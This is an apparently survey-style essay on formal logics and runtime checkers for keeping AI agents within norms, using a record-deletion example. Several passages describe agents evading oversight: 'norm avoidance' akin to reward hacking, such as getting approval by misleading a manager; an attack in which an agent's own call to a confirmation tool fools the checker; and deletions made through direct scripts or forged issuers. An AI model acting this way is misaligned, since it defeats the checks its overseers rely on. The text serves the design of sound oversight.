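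The drawback is that the later links can look like acceptable alternatives to obeying the ban. A report doesn't bring the records back, and an agent that treats "delete and report" as a way to satisfy the chain has misunderstood the ban. The log should therefore keep the violation on record even after the agent has repaired it. For the same reason, a company should put a duty in the chain only if it regards that duty as making up for the breach. Otherwise, it can write the duty as a separate rule that applies after the breach.

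### Violations and exceptions

Rules with exceptions need different treatment. Suppose the company bans unapproved deletion except when a court orders immediate erasure. The ban doesn't apply to an agent that erases records under such an order, so the agent has broken no rule, but it would break the ban if it deleted them without approval or an order. In both cases a more specific rule may determine what the agent should do next, so a program can easily confuse an exception with a violation.

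The 2025 paper *A logic for default deontic reasoning* writes norms as rules of inference, without an operator O. Each rule has two sets of formulas, and it applies only if the known facts imply every formula in the first set and none in the second. In one of the paper's examples, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night, so "It is night" goes in the second set. The court order would go in the second set of the rule against unapproved deletion.

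This logic also handles Chisholm's puzzle, by requiring obligations to be consistent with the facts. If the facts include u, the ban can't produce ¬u as a present obligation. The no-report rule doesn't apply because its condition isn't met, and the report rule produces s. The agent gets the right instruction, without contradiction or pragmatic oddity. But the ban is now missing from the output, just as it would be if a court order had blocked it. To find the violation, a checker has to go back to the rules and see whether the ban produced nothing because the agent had already done the forbidden thing, which is a violation, or because an exception applied, which is not.

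Many default logics also let a more specific rule override a more general one. Tan (2013) warns in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* that this can keep violations from counting as violations. Suppose the company adds a damage-limiting rule: if the agent deletes records without approval, it must delete only ones that have a backup. This rule is more specific than the ban, and obeying it involves an unapproved deletion. A program that always let the more specific rule override would treat it as an exception to the ban, so an agent that deleted backed-up records without approval would have violated no rule. The company should therefore mark each specific rule as either an exception or a contrary-to-duty obligation, because a rule's specificity doesn't determine which it is.

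## How should an agent choose when it cannot comply with every norm?

A logic can represent conflicting norms without determining which one the agent should follow. If a customer has a right to have records deleted and a court has ordered the company to keep them, the agent will break a norm whatever it does. Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and have the agent choose the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. They simplify the logic to make that choice easy to compute.

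### Obligations about single letters

In Engesser and Ciabattoni's fragment of Chellas's logic, each obligation or prohibition applies to a single propositional letter or to another norm, so the fragment contains Od and Fd but not O(d∧s), O(d∨s) or O(d→a). The restriction draws on Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy that understood each command as having a single goal.

Allowing only norms about single letters rules out both O⊤ and Ross's paradox, since each needs an obligation about a compound formula. But a norm about a single letter can still be unbreakable, such as Fd on a read-only database, so a designer who wants the stronger violability principle has to check separately that each norm can be violated.

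The restriction also makes reasoning much easier. In Chellas's logic, Od implies another obligation only if d implies what that obligation requires, and no letter implies a different letter. A program can therefore treat Od, Oa and Fd as extra letters, independent of d and a, and reason about them in ordinary propositional logic. As in Chellas's full logic, Od and Fd can both be true.

The deletion norm O(d→a) now needs a new form. Engesser and Ciabattoni add conditional norms, O(p|φ) and F(p|φ), where p is again a letter or a norm but the condition φ can be any formula. The deletion norm becomes F(d|¬a), which forbids deletion without approval. These norms allow factual detachment, so F(d|¬a) and ¬a imply Fd. A designer could also write O(a|d), which makes approval obligatory when the agent deletes. An unapproved deletion violates either version, but F(d|¬a) is better guidance because it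 forbids the deletion itself.

The conditional norm F(d|¬a), which forbids d without approval, holds only if someone has issued it. The implication ¬a→Fd is true whenever there is approval, even if no one has issued the norm. Detachment adds one ordinary implication for each conditional norm, here (F(d|¬a)∧¬a)→Fd, so a solver for propositional logic is still sufficient. Deciding whether a set of norms and facts is satisfiable is NP-complete, as in propositional logic.

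### Adding up violations

A violation requires the norm to be in force. The remaining conditions depend on the kind of norm:

| Norm | The agent violates it when |
|---|---|
| O(p\|φ) | φ is true and p is false |
| F(p\|φ) | φ is true and p is true |
| Op | p is false |
| Fp | p is true |

Each norm has a positive whole number as its weight, and a decision's penalty is the sum of the weights of the norms it violates. If the customer's right to deletion has weight 2 and the court order has weight 5, keeping the records has a penalty of 2 and deleting them has a penalty of 5, so the agent keeps them. The designer should count each rule only once, because a list that contains both F(d|¬a) and the prohibition Fd that follows from it would penalize the agent twice for one deletion.

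In the simplified logic, a duty to obtain approval doesn't follow from a duty to delete and the deletion norm. Minimising violations partly makes up for this. If the agent can get approval, then getting it and deleting the records violates neither norm, so the agent will prefer doing both to any option that violates a norm.

Contrary-to-duty obligations also need no special machinery, because breaking both the ban and the duty to report carries a higher total penalty than breaking the ban alone, whatever the weights. Exceptions are harder to handle. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving a more specific norm a higher weight than the general norm it overrides. The agent then makes the right choice, but the exception still counts as a violation. It is better to write the exception into the general norm's condition.

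### When the agent doesn't know which norms apply

Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Let r now stand for "the car moves right", e for "an emergency vehicle is approaching" and c for "there is a cyclist on the right". The car has two norms. O(r|e), with weight 1, requires it to move right to make way for an emergency vehicle, and F(r|c), with weight 2, forbids it to move right if there is a cyclist there. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist.

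| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent judges each decision by the worst case consistent with its beliefs, so it doesn't move right. This is also the best decision given the facts if there is a cyclist, but if there isn't, the car has held up an emergency vehicle when it could have moved right without violating any norm.

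Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because the best case is unrealistic and a plain average would treat all the possibilities as equally likely. This is very cautious, since with these weights even a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist keeps the car where it is. If the car could estimate the probability of a cyclist and minimised its expected penalty, it would move right whenever that probability was below one half.

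They remove the gap between beliefs and facts by rewriting the norms. Let Bφ mean that the agent believes φ. Beliefs can be false, but they are consistent, and the agent always knows what it believes. The new norms, both with weight 1, are:

- O(r | Be ∧ B¬c): move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and believe there is no cyclist.
- F(r | ¬B¬c): don't move right unless you believe there is no cyclist.

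Suppose there is no cyclist, but the car doesn't know this. Moving right then has a penalty of 1 and staying has a penalty of 0, whether calculated from the car's beliefs or from the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two calculations always agree under two assumptions. The first is that the norms are "local", meaning that their conditions concern only the agent's own beliefs, and that the agent has a view on which norms exist and on anything they require that it doesn't decide itself. The second is that the agent's beliefs about whatever it doesn't control are true.

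The rewriting gives the car no new information, and the emergency vehicle still has to wait. The disagreement disappears because the rules no longer require the car to make way when it is unsure. As a result, a checker reading the log would find full compliance instead of the failure to yield it would have found under the original norms, even if the car could have found out about the cyclist by looking.

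The deletion norm has the same problem. An agent that wrongly believes it has approval violates F(d|¬a) but not F(d|¬Ba), "don't delete unless you believe there is approval". To apply the belief version, a checker would also need to know what the agent believed, which Anthropic found hard to establish in the 2026 incidents. The company can give the agent the belief version as guidance and keep the factual version for the checker. The checker then records an honest mistake as a violation. Slavkovik and colleagues recommend a milder response to unintentional violations, and they use such violations to find where the rules or the interface need to be clearer.

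The company should also require the agent to check before it acts. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language cannot express an obligation to hold a belief, but it can express an obligation to perform an action, such as looking for cyclists or querying the approval system.

### Letting a solver decide

For local norms, Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the agent's choice into a standard optimisation problem called weighted partial MaxSAT. Its input is a list of propositional clauses. Some are "hard" and must be true, while the others are "soft" and each have a weight. The solver searches for a truth assignment that makes every hard clause true and minimises the total weight of the false soft clauses.

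The translation gives each norm n a new letter zₙ, meaning "the agent violates n". A hard constraint makes zₙ equivalent to the violation condition of n, with the agent's beliefs already filled in. The soft clause ¬zₙ carries the norm's weight. In the rewritten driving example, the car hasn't ruled out a cyclist, so it can't violate the duty to move right, and that duty's letter is false. The prohibition's letter is equivalent to r, "the car moves right". Making r false satisfies both soft clauses, so in the solver's answer the car doesn't move right.

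The translation takes polynomial time, although solving the translated problem can be slow in the worst case. The translation doesn't cover the original driving example, whose conditions are facts the car may not know. Engesser and Ciabattoni plan to extend the method to such cases. They have not yet implemented the translation or tested how well it scales.

### Penalties for whole plans

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) presents an implemented framework that uses answer set programming to choose a whole sequence of actions. A designer writes rules in a policy language and assigns them penalty points, from 1 to 3 in the examples. The points can depend on how bad the breach is, so driving 25 mph over the limit incurs more than driving 7 mph over. Rules can override one another, and an overridden rule incurs no penalty, so exceptions don't count as violations.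 For each step of a plan, the program records which rules the agent breaks and how many points each breach adds.

The operator chooses between two modes. The normal mode minimises penalties first and travel time second, and the emergency mode reverses this order. On one journey across a small simulated town, the normal plan took 67 units of time and broke no rules, partly by waiting for a stopped school bus. The emergency plan took 30 units and incurred 15 penalty points for passing a "Do not enter" sign and speeding on all four stretches of road.

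Tummala and Inclezan exclude some rules from this trade. They assign a very high penalty to breaking rules that protect pedestrians and school-bus passengers, and a hard constraint rejects any plan that incurs it. If every available plan would harm someone, the designer can replace this constraint with an instruction to minimise such violations before anything else.

The new program was compared with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose "risky" mode ignored the rules and looked for the plan with the fewest steps. In one emergency, the older program drove past pedestrians who were crossing, while the new one stopped for them. In a test domain of nine rooms, the new program was faster, taking under half a second per problem against two to three and a half seconds. In the traffic domain it was slower, taking about 4 to 19 seconds against less than 2, mainly because it also had to choose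 good speeds. A later optimisation reduced its time to about 3 to 6 seconds.

The plan that stopped for pedestrians also shows how strongly the penalty scale affects the agent's behavior. The car approached the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. Slowing to 65 mph would have changed neither its penalty nor its travel time, because the program assigns the same travel time to all speeds above 55 mph and the same penalty to all speeds at least 20 mph over the limit.

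### Do weights turn norms into prices?

Someone who pays the price of a thing is entitled to it and has done nothing wrong. Weights and penalty points look like prices because an agent can accept one penalty to avoid another. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's method, three violations of weight 1 outweigh one of weight 2, so the car would move towards a cyclist to avoid breaking three minor rules. A designer who rejects that trade needs to give the rule protecting the cyclist a weight greater than all the minor ones combined, or make it a hard constraint.

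The method adds up only violations and ignores speed, profit and convenience. If the agent knows of a decision that breaks no norm, it will take it, however small the weights are. This makes the method stricter than one that also counts gains, where a large enough gain would justify a violation.

This protection is easy to lose because an instruction to do a task is itself an obligation. Suppose the company gives "finish the clean-up today" a weight of 5 and the deletion norm a weight of 2. If the manager hasn't answered by the evening, the agent will delete the records without approval. Tummala and Inclezan's emergency mode weakens the protection further by putting time ahead of penalties. An agent in this mode will accept any number of penalty points to save one unit of time, as long as the plan respects the hard constraint.

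Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared penalties with constraints in 1,000 simulated rescue missions. A vehicle had to reach an assigned victim before a deadline, and a norm prohibited it from entering hazard zones. When hazards also slowed the vehicle down, the agent that received a penalty for entering them broke the norm more often than any other agent, including one that ignored the norm. Agents that treated the norm as a constraint never broke it. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because the agent earned 100 points for a rescue and lost only 1 for each unit of exposure to hazards. When hazards did not slow the vehicle, the best of the agents that obeyed the norm completed 81% of assigned rescues, while the agent that ignored it completed all of them.

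Weights don't necessarily measure how serious a violation is, either. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan train a simulated merchant by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and punishments. They rank the norms and compute the smallest punishments that make the merchant respect the ranking. Reaching the market before sunset ranks above avoiding dangerous areas, yet the punishment is 15.5 for violating the first norm and 57.5 for violating the second. In another experiment, where the other norm is different, the punishment for entering a dangerous area is only 2.9. These numbers depend on what else the merchant stands to gain or lose, so they would be misleading in a company's compliance report as a measure of how serious each violation is.

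An agent can avoid trading compliance against task reward by ranking the two objectives strictly. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives compliance and the task separate reward functions. If an agent maximises compliance first and uses the task only to break ties, the size of the punishment doesn't matter. But Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026) that under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, since every trip carries some risk.

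They therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one, and search for punishments that produce this behaviour. In one test, a Pac-Man agent had to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, but a lower-ranked norm forbade eating ghosts. An agent trained without norms ate 3.6 ghosts per game on average and missed the deadline in 73% of games. With the norms, it ate about one ghost per game and missed the deadline in under 4% of games, so it broke the lower norm about as often as the higher one required.

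Defenders of weights can reply that a violation stays on record whatever the agent chose, whereas paying a price leaves no breach to review. Engesser and Ciabattoni's violation conditions include the norm itself, so the norm is still in force when the agent picks the lesser evil, and the log shows a breach. Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them. If the company decides that the agent had a good reason and waives the sanction, the case is still marked as a breach, with a waiver.

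This is a good defence of the checker, but it doesn't affect how the agent chooses. An agent that minimises a total makes the same decision whether its designer calls the numbers penalties or prices. The record makes a difference only if someone acts on it, for instance by changing the weights or withdrawing the agent's access. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a car owner who always speeds to show that they can afford the fines. Recording each offence doesn't stop this owner, who wants people to notice, and the researchers conclude that the sanctions have to change.

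The reply also fails when the agent prevents the norm from applying. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted. An agent that gets approval by misleading the manager doesn't violate F(d|¬a), because the approval exists. A car that never looks for cyclists never acquires the duty to move right under the rewritten norms. Neither log contains a violation of these norms, so the company also needs norms against misleading the manager and failing to look for cyclists.

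## How is compliance checked?

Finding no violations in a log is evidence of compliance only if the checker would have found any that occurred. That depends on how the company wrote the norm, what the log records and when someone checks it.

### Before, during and after a run

Before the agent starts work, engineers can search a model of it for possible runs that break a norm. While the agent is working, a monitor can compare each action with the norms. Afterwards, an auditor can review the log.

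*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) separates model checking, which tests a property against a specified system, from runtime verification, which tests it against observations of the running system. Model checking covers every run that the model allows, but the result applies to the real agent only if the model is accurate. Monitors and auditors check only the runs that the real agent actually performs. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes verifying a whole system that contains a language model as impractical at present, and treats runtime checks as a complement to design checks rather than a replacement.

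A monitor and an auditor can use the same norm. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores an agent's completed log against a set of rules. It can also use those rules to check each action the agent proposes, adding the action to the log so far and allowing it only if the longer log breaks no rule. A monitor that blocks actions this way is an enforced constraint. But it can't block an omission. If the agent fails to send a report, there is no action to reject, so the monitor can only record the failure and alert someone.

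### Violations on a trace

A trace is a finite, ordered record of an agent's states and actions. For norms about time, each entry needs a timestamp, and a final clock reading should show when the record ends. Here, the situation in which a violation occurs is a moment in the trace together with everything recorded before it.

For traces, the deletion norm becomes:

For every record x and time t, if the agent deletes x at t, a manager approved the deletion of x before t.

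*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas of this kind, in a temporal logic that can refer to the past and to particular objects. Without the reference to x, approval to delete one record would cover all the others. The logic can also express a time limit on an approval. In one of the paper's tests, an agent may export data only within 24 hours of receiving consent. An export after 12 hours complies, but one after 48 hours is a violation unless someone has renewed the consent.

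With a deadline of 60 seconds, the duty to report becomes:

Whenever the agent deletes a record without approval, it reports that deletion no later than 60 seconds afterward.

Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, list the parts that a norm may need: conditions that activate and deactivate it, a condition for fulfilment or violation, a deadline, a repair and a punishment. In their example, a norm against littering applies to people from the moment they enter a plaza until they leave. Dropping rubbish violates the norm and activates another, which requires the person to pick the rubbish up within a few time steps or pay a fine. The duty to report an unapproved deletion works the same way.

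Mellema and Dignum also label each violation with the time it occurred. In some earlier logics, a world either was or wasn't in violation, so they couldn't represent an agent breaking the same norm twice. Suppose the agent deletes one record without approval at second 10 and another at second 50. It must then send one report by second 70 and another by second 110. If it sends a single report at second 65 without naming a record, the checker can't determine which duty the agent has fulfilled.

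On a given trace, the agent may have violated the norm or fulfilled it, the norm may never have come into force, or the outcome may still be open because the deadline hasn't arrived. A checker that outputs only "compliant" or "violating" doesn't distinguish an agent that met its duty to report from one that never had that duty.

### Why a duty needs a deadline

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which mean that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction precise. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that if a run breaks a safety property, some finite initial part of the run is enough to prove it. Any finite run can still be continued so that it satisfies a given liveness property.

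The deletion norm is a safety property. Once a trace contains an unapproved deletion, nothing later can make the agent compliant. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) calls such a trace a "bad prefix".

The duty "After an unapproved deletion, report it eventually" has no bad prefix, meaning no finite sequence of events that guarantees a violation. However long the agent has gone without reporting, it could still report later. A monitor can therefore confirm that the agent has fulfilled this duty, but never that the agent has broken it.

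If the rule covers every unapproved deletion the agent may ever make, the monitor can't confirm compliance either, because the agent could always delete another record and never report it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the simpler example of an event occurring infinitely often, which no finite trace can prove or disprove.

Design checks don't have this limitation. A model checker can search a model for a loop in which the agent runs forever without reporting, which would prove that the design allows a violation. Copying rules from a design specification into a monitor is therefore risky. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) points out that many liveness properties commonly used in design checks are not monitorable.

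An auditor can judge a rule such as "report eventually" if the run ends, because the rule then means "report before the end of the run". Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules out of their online checks and test them once the agent has finished. This works for an agent with a single task, but an agent that maintains a database may run for years before the rules are tested.

A 60-second deadline makes the duty to report a safety property. If 60 seconds pass after an unapproved deletion without a report, the agent has broken the norm, and a late report can't change that. But the log has no entry for an unsent report, so a monitor that runs only when a new entry arrives won't detect the violation until the agent does something else. The monitor therefore needs its own clock. In Mellema and Dignum's logic, the checker looks for a violation by omission when the deadline arrives. It goes back to the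 moment the duty began and checks whether the agent fulfilled it in time.

### Two traces for every norm

The violability axiom accepts the norm "report eventually", because an agent that never reports breaks it. But because logs are finite, no one can detect this violation from a log, so checking compliance requires a stricter test. For each norm, the company should be able to produce two finite traces, one in which the agent breaks the norm and one in which the norm is in force and the agent doesn't break it.

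Three short traces are enough to test both norms in the example. All three concern the same record and end with the clock at 80 seconds.

| Trace | Deletion norm | Report within 60 seconds | Report eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Approval at second 5, deletion at 10 | complies | not in force | not in force |
| **2.** No approval, deletion at 10, report at 45 | **violated** at 10 | fulfilled at 45 | fulfilled at 45 |
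| **3.** No approval, deletion at 10, no report | **violated** at 10 | **violated** after 70 | still open |

The deletion norm passes the test with traces 1 and 3, and the 60-second duty passes with traces 2 and 3. "Report eventually" fails because its outcome in trace 3 stays open however late the clock reading is. The 60-second duty would also be open if the log in trace 3 stopped at second 40.

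The trace that breaks the norm corresponds to the requirement that a violation be possible, ◊¬φ. The compliant trace corresponds to "ought implies can", ◊φ, with the added condition that the norm is in force. Trace 1 can't serve as the compliant trace for the duty to report because it doesn't meet this condition. It would look the same if a spelling mistake in the rule kept the duty from ever coming into force. Similarly, the compliant trace for the deletion norm should contain a deletion, because an agent that does nothing would comply even if the checker couldn't recognise an approval.

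Engineers should produce these traces by running commands on a test copy of the database, because a trace typed by hand could show a violation that the real log can never contain. For example, the faulty approval field always reads "yes", so the real log can never show a missing approval.

### Allowed and disallowed states

Checking the design requires a model in which some of the agent's possible states are violations. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, start from a standard model of distributed computer systems, in which each agent has a set of local states. A local state contains all the information the agent has, and a global state combines one local state for each agent with a state of their environment. Lomuscio and Sergot then divide each agent's local states into green states, which are allowed, and red states, which are not. Every agent must have at least one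 green state.

In "Deontic Interpreted Systems", Oᵢφ is true if φ holds in every global state where agent i is in a green state. Despite the symbol, the paper warns against reading Oᵢφ as "it is obligatory for agent i that φ". It means that φ holds whenever agent i is functioning correctly. The warning is justified because the logic is normal and stronger than SDL, so it includes the same obligations that nobody issued, such as O⊤. A checker should therefore detect violations by looking for red states and ignore which formulas Oᵢφ are true.

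The colour of a local state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, and the logic has no operators for time. To model the 60-second duty, a designer would have to include the necessary history in the local state, for instance "deleted without approval 61 seconds ago, no report sent", and colour that state red. Lomuscio and Sergot mention colouring whole runs instead, but don't develop the idea.

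Lomuscio and Sergot apply the model to a sender that transmits one bit to a receiver over an unreliable channel. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver stays silent until it has the bit. If both follow this protocol, a sender that gets an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit. Lomuscio and Sergot then add red states in which the receiver acknowledges a bit it hasn't received. An acknowledged sender now knows that the bit has arrived only *on the assumption that* the receiver is functioning correctly. They define an operator for this kind of knowledge. Adding a controller that blocks false acknowledgements restores the original result, provided that the controller works.

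The same analysis would be useful for the deletion example. If the security team has received no report for more than a minute, it can conclude that no unapproved deletion happened before then only if it assumes that the agent obeys its duty to report. The team would receive no report whether the agent broke both norms or neither. Checking the design can reveal this dependence before the agent starts work, and the company can then have the database itself report deletions.

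### Checking a learned policy

Nobody writes the policy of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so engineers cannot read its rules as they can those of a protocol. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) tried two ways of making such agents comply. One removes non-compliant actions from the agent's options while the agent runs, and chooses the lesser evil if no compliant action remains. The other penalises violations during training. Both methods were effective but flawed in experiments with simple computer games, and Neufeld recommends using them together.

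Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, check an agent's policy before it is used. They model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the rewards and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. In their logic, an agent ought to do whatever its best policies guarantee, where the best policies are those with the highest expected reward. Their program computes a best policy, removes every action that this policy doesn't choose, and uses existing model-checking software to test whether the remaining system satisfies the formula being checked.

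Obligation in this sense depends on the rewards. In the main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital, and its designers want it to avoid a playground. If the rewards favour the short route over the playground, the drone has no obligation in this logic to avoid it. A failed check therefore shows that the rewards don't match the designers' norm, which is useful to know before training is finished. It does not show a violation by the drone.

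Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then revise the policy. Wind blows the drone off course in 30% of its moves, so they require it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The policy with the highest expected reward, 142, almost never avoids it. Their most successful method improves the drone's chance of avoiding the playground whenever that chance is below 0.75, and otherwise improves the expected reward. The resulting policy stays close to the threshold and has an expected reward of almost 120. Another method, which averages the two directions of improvement, produces a policy that almost always avoids the playground but has an expected reward of just under 110.

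A requirement of this form fails the two-trace test, because no single flight can break it. A drone that crosses the playground on one flight in five satisfies it, and each of those flights is consistent with the policy the designers approved. An auditor would have to estimate the rate from many flights. If the designers want to count each crossing as a violation, they need a separate norm for individual flights, "do not fly over the playground". They can then use the 0.75 threshold to decide how many violations to tolerate.

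Another experiment shows that agents trained under an enforced constraint may not learn to comply without it. In 24 randomly generated grids, coins carried a reward, but agents had to avoid the squares containing them with a probability above 0.75. During training, a "shield" blocked any action that would break this requirement. Agents that learnt only from rewards never took a forbidden action with the shield in place, but without it their average probability of compliance would have been below 0.2, because they had no reason to learn to avoid squares they couldn't enter. Nobody could have detected this from a log of the training period.

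In the published timings, checking each obligation took only 20 to 25 seconds on an ordinary laptop. The model, which represented a cart balancing a pole, had 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. It was an approximation built from recorded runs, so the reliability of the results depends on how accurate it is.

The policies in this work also have no memory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered allowing the drone to cross the playground if it had first stopped at a checkpoint for a safety inspection. Stopping there and then crossing should have been the best plan, but a policy that chooses actions by location alone can't change the drone's route after the inspection, and its expected reward was below 40. Similarly, the deletion norm allows deletion only after approval, so the model would have to include the approval in the agent's state.

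Later work has concentrated on training. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) start with a policy that meets the requirement and improve its reward step by step, making only changes that keep it compliant. They prove that the method ends with a compliant policy that no single change can improve, though a better one may exist. Random exploration can help find it, but in one of their tests, on a six-state model, at most 42 of 100 runs did so.

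In a 2026 thesis, Alcaraz adds a supervisor that judges violations while the agent learns. Advisers representing different stakeholders give arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, so an agent that acts under a valid exception receives no penalty. Alcaraz tested the method on a simulated taxi. He acknowledges that learning by trial and error does not guarantee what the agent learns, and leaves formal guarantees to future work. A company that trained an agent this way would still have to check the finished policy or monitor the agent.

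### What a check can miss

A checker can only use facts that the log contains. Kekatos and colleagues examined whether three published collections of agent logs could be used to check norms about approval and time. AgentDojo, which records attempts to mislead agents with planted instructions, has no explicit approvals in 6,899 runs. STAC, a collection of attacks spread over several steps, has explicit approvals in 6 of 483 cases, and R-Judge, a set of safe and unsafe agent records, has them in 2 of 571. None of the three has real timestamps.

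If the log never records approvals, a checker treats "no deletion without approval" as "no deletion". Kekatos and colleagues checked five general norms of this kind on AgentDojo, and the checker reported violations in 70.1% of successful attacks but also in 29.3% of harmless runs. They note that a simple list of risky actions would have produced the same results. When a log doesn't record approvals, a checker should give no verdict instead of assuming that there was no approval.

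One proposal is for every log entry to have twelve fields, including the time, the actor, the object acted on, an identifier for the approval, and the system's state before and after the action. New fields won't help if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. In τ-bench, a collection in which agents must ask users to confirm changes, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain an approval before the first change.

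A checker will also apply a badly written norm exactly as written. In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something, which is the harmful step. The checker reported no violation because it counted the agent's own call to the confirmation tool as an approval. Kekatos and colleagues ran their norms through several monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness. All of them flagged the same 347 of the 483 attacks, so none caught this deletion. The proof guarantees that the monitor evaluates the formula correctly, but not that the formula expresses what the company meant by "approval". Even a genuine approval may not be enough because, as Sulc points out, a log entry doesn't establish that the person who approved an action had the authority to do so.

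The two-trace test would have exposed this mistake only if someone had thought to include a deletion that the agent confirmed itself. More traces help, particularly ones that come close to breaking the norm, such as an approval for a different record or one that arrives a second after the deletion. They still can't prove the rule is right in every case.

Passing every test does not prove that the agent will comply. An agent that deletes without approval in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 300 independent test runs. This figure assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work and that each one gives the agent a reason to delete something. A test report should therefore state how often each norm was in force, because runs in which the agent had no reason to delete anything provide no evidence about the deletion norm.

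## Does formal logic suit norms for language-model agents?

Companies usually give language-model agents their rules in ordinary language, as part of the text the model reads before it starts work. A checker needs the same rules in a formal language. Maintaining both versions is worth the effort only if the formal version does something the text can't.

### A policy engine outside the model

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that checks each action of a language-model agent against a formal policy before the agent takes it. Its policy language, Rei, has permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations that release an agent from an obligation. When two rules conflict, priority rules determine which one applies.

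In one example, an agent makes payments for a financial company. A prohibition stops it from making high-value payments on its own, but a permission with higher priority allows a payment that the treasury has approved. The approved payment creates a duty to file a report with a US financial regulator within 15 days. A dispensation cancels this duty if the law exempts the customer from such reports.

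The system handles each action in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A program intercepts the agent's tool call or message and reduces it to three items: who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. It discards any credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** The policy engine looks for rules that match. It returns "permit", "prohibit" or, if no rule permits the action, a denial by default. An error or a timeout also counts as a denial.
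3. **Apply.** If the verdict is "permit", the action goes ahead, and the agent receives the result along with a description of any new duty. Otherwise the agent receives a message that the action violates the policy.

The language model has no part in the verdict, so the engine still blocks a forbidden action if an attacker tricks the model into attempting it. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it for communication between programs, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

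The prototype is incomplete in other ways. It checks a credential's issuer against a list of trusted issuers but doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so an agent that could forge a trusted issuer's name could approve its own deletions. It also has no tool for finding contradictions in a policy, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents.

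Even a small policy is easy to get wrong. As printed, the payments policy contains no permission for ordinary payments. Since the engine denies anything that no rule permits, the agent couldn't make a small payment without the treasury's approval, although the description restricts only large ones. The agent would also have to file a report after every approved payment, whatever its size. Testing one small payment with approval and one without would reveal both mistakes.

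### Blocked actions and missed duties

AgenticRei treats prohibitions as enforced constraints and obligations as norms that the agent can violate. The engine blocks a prohibited action, so the agent can't violate the prohibition through any channel that the engine controls. But an agent that has permission to install software must then notify the chief security officer, and it can fail to do so. The system registers this duty, with a deadline, before the agent receives the result of the installation, so the duty takes effect whatever the agent does. Only the agent can fulfil it, and if the deadline passes without a notification, the system escalates the matter.

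It is still unsettled what should count as evidence that the agent has fulfilled a duty. Joshi and colleagues propose that the security officer's system issue a signed receipt, which would go into the same database as the duty. One query could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt.

The deletion norm is easy to write in Rei. The company prohibits deletion, permits it with a credential from the manager, and gives the permission priority. The duty to report an unapproved deletion is harder to write. In the published examples, every duty follows from a permitted action, but this one follows from an action the engine should have blocked. An unapproved deletion can still happen, for instance if the agent runs a script that connects to the database directly, and the engine would have no record of it. To apply the reporting duty, the company would have to monitor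 the database itself as well as the agent's tool calls.

### Obligations in other policy languages

Many companies already use policy languages to control access to their systems. Joshi and colleagues compare Rei with four of these languages: Rego, Cedar, XACML and ODRL. ODRL was designed for rights over digital content.

| Language | Duties | Conflicts between rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rego | no construct for them; the author writes a separate rule that looks for evidence of the required action | depend on the order in which policy files load |
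| Cedar | no construct for them | a prohibition always overrides a permission |
| XACML | instructions to the program that enforces the verdict, with no tracking afterwards | a fixed method for each set of policies |
| ODRL | part of the language, but with no enforcement or tracking | no priorities between particular rules |
| Rei, in AgenticRei | attached to permissions, with deadlines and escalation | priorities between named rules |

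This comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, and a company can get the same effect without the missing construct. For example, a program that uses Cedar could start a timer whenever it permits an installation. But the duty would then exist only in that program's code, where someone reading the policy wouldn't find it. Cedar is sufficient for the deletion norm alone if the author writes the exception for approved deletions into the prohibition's own condition.

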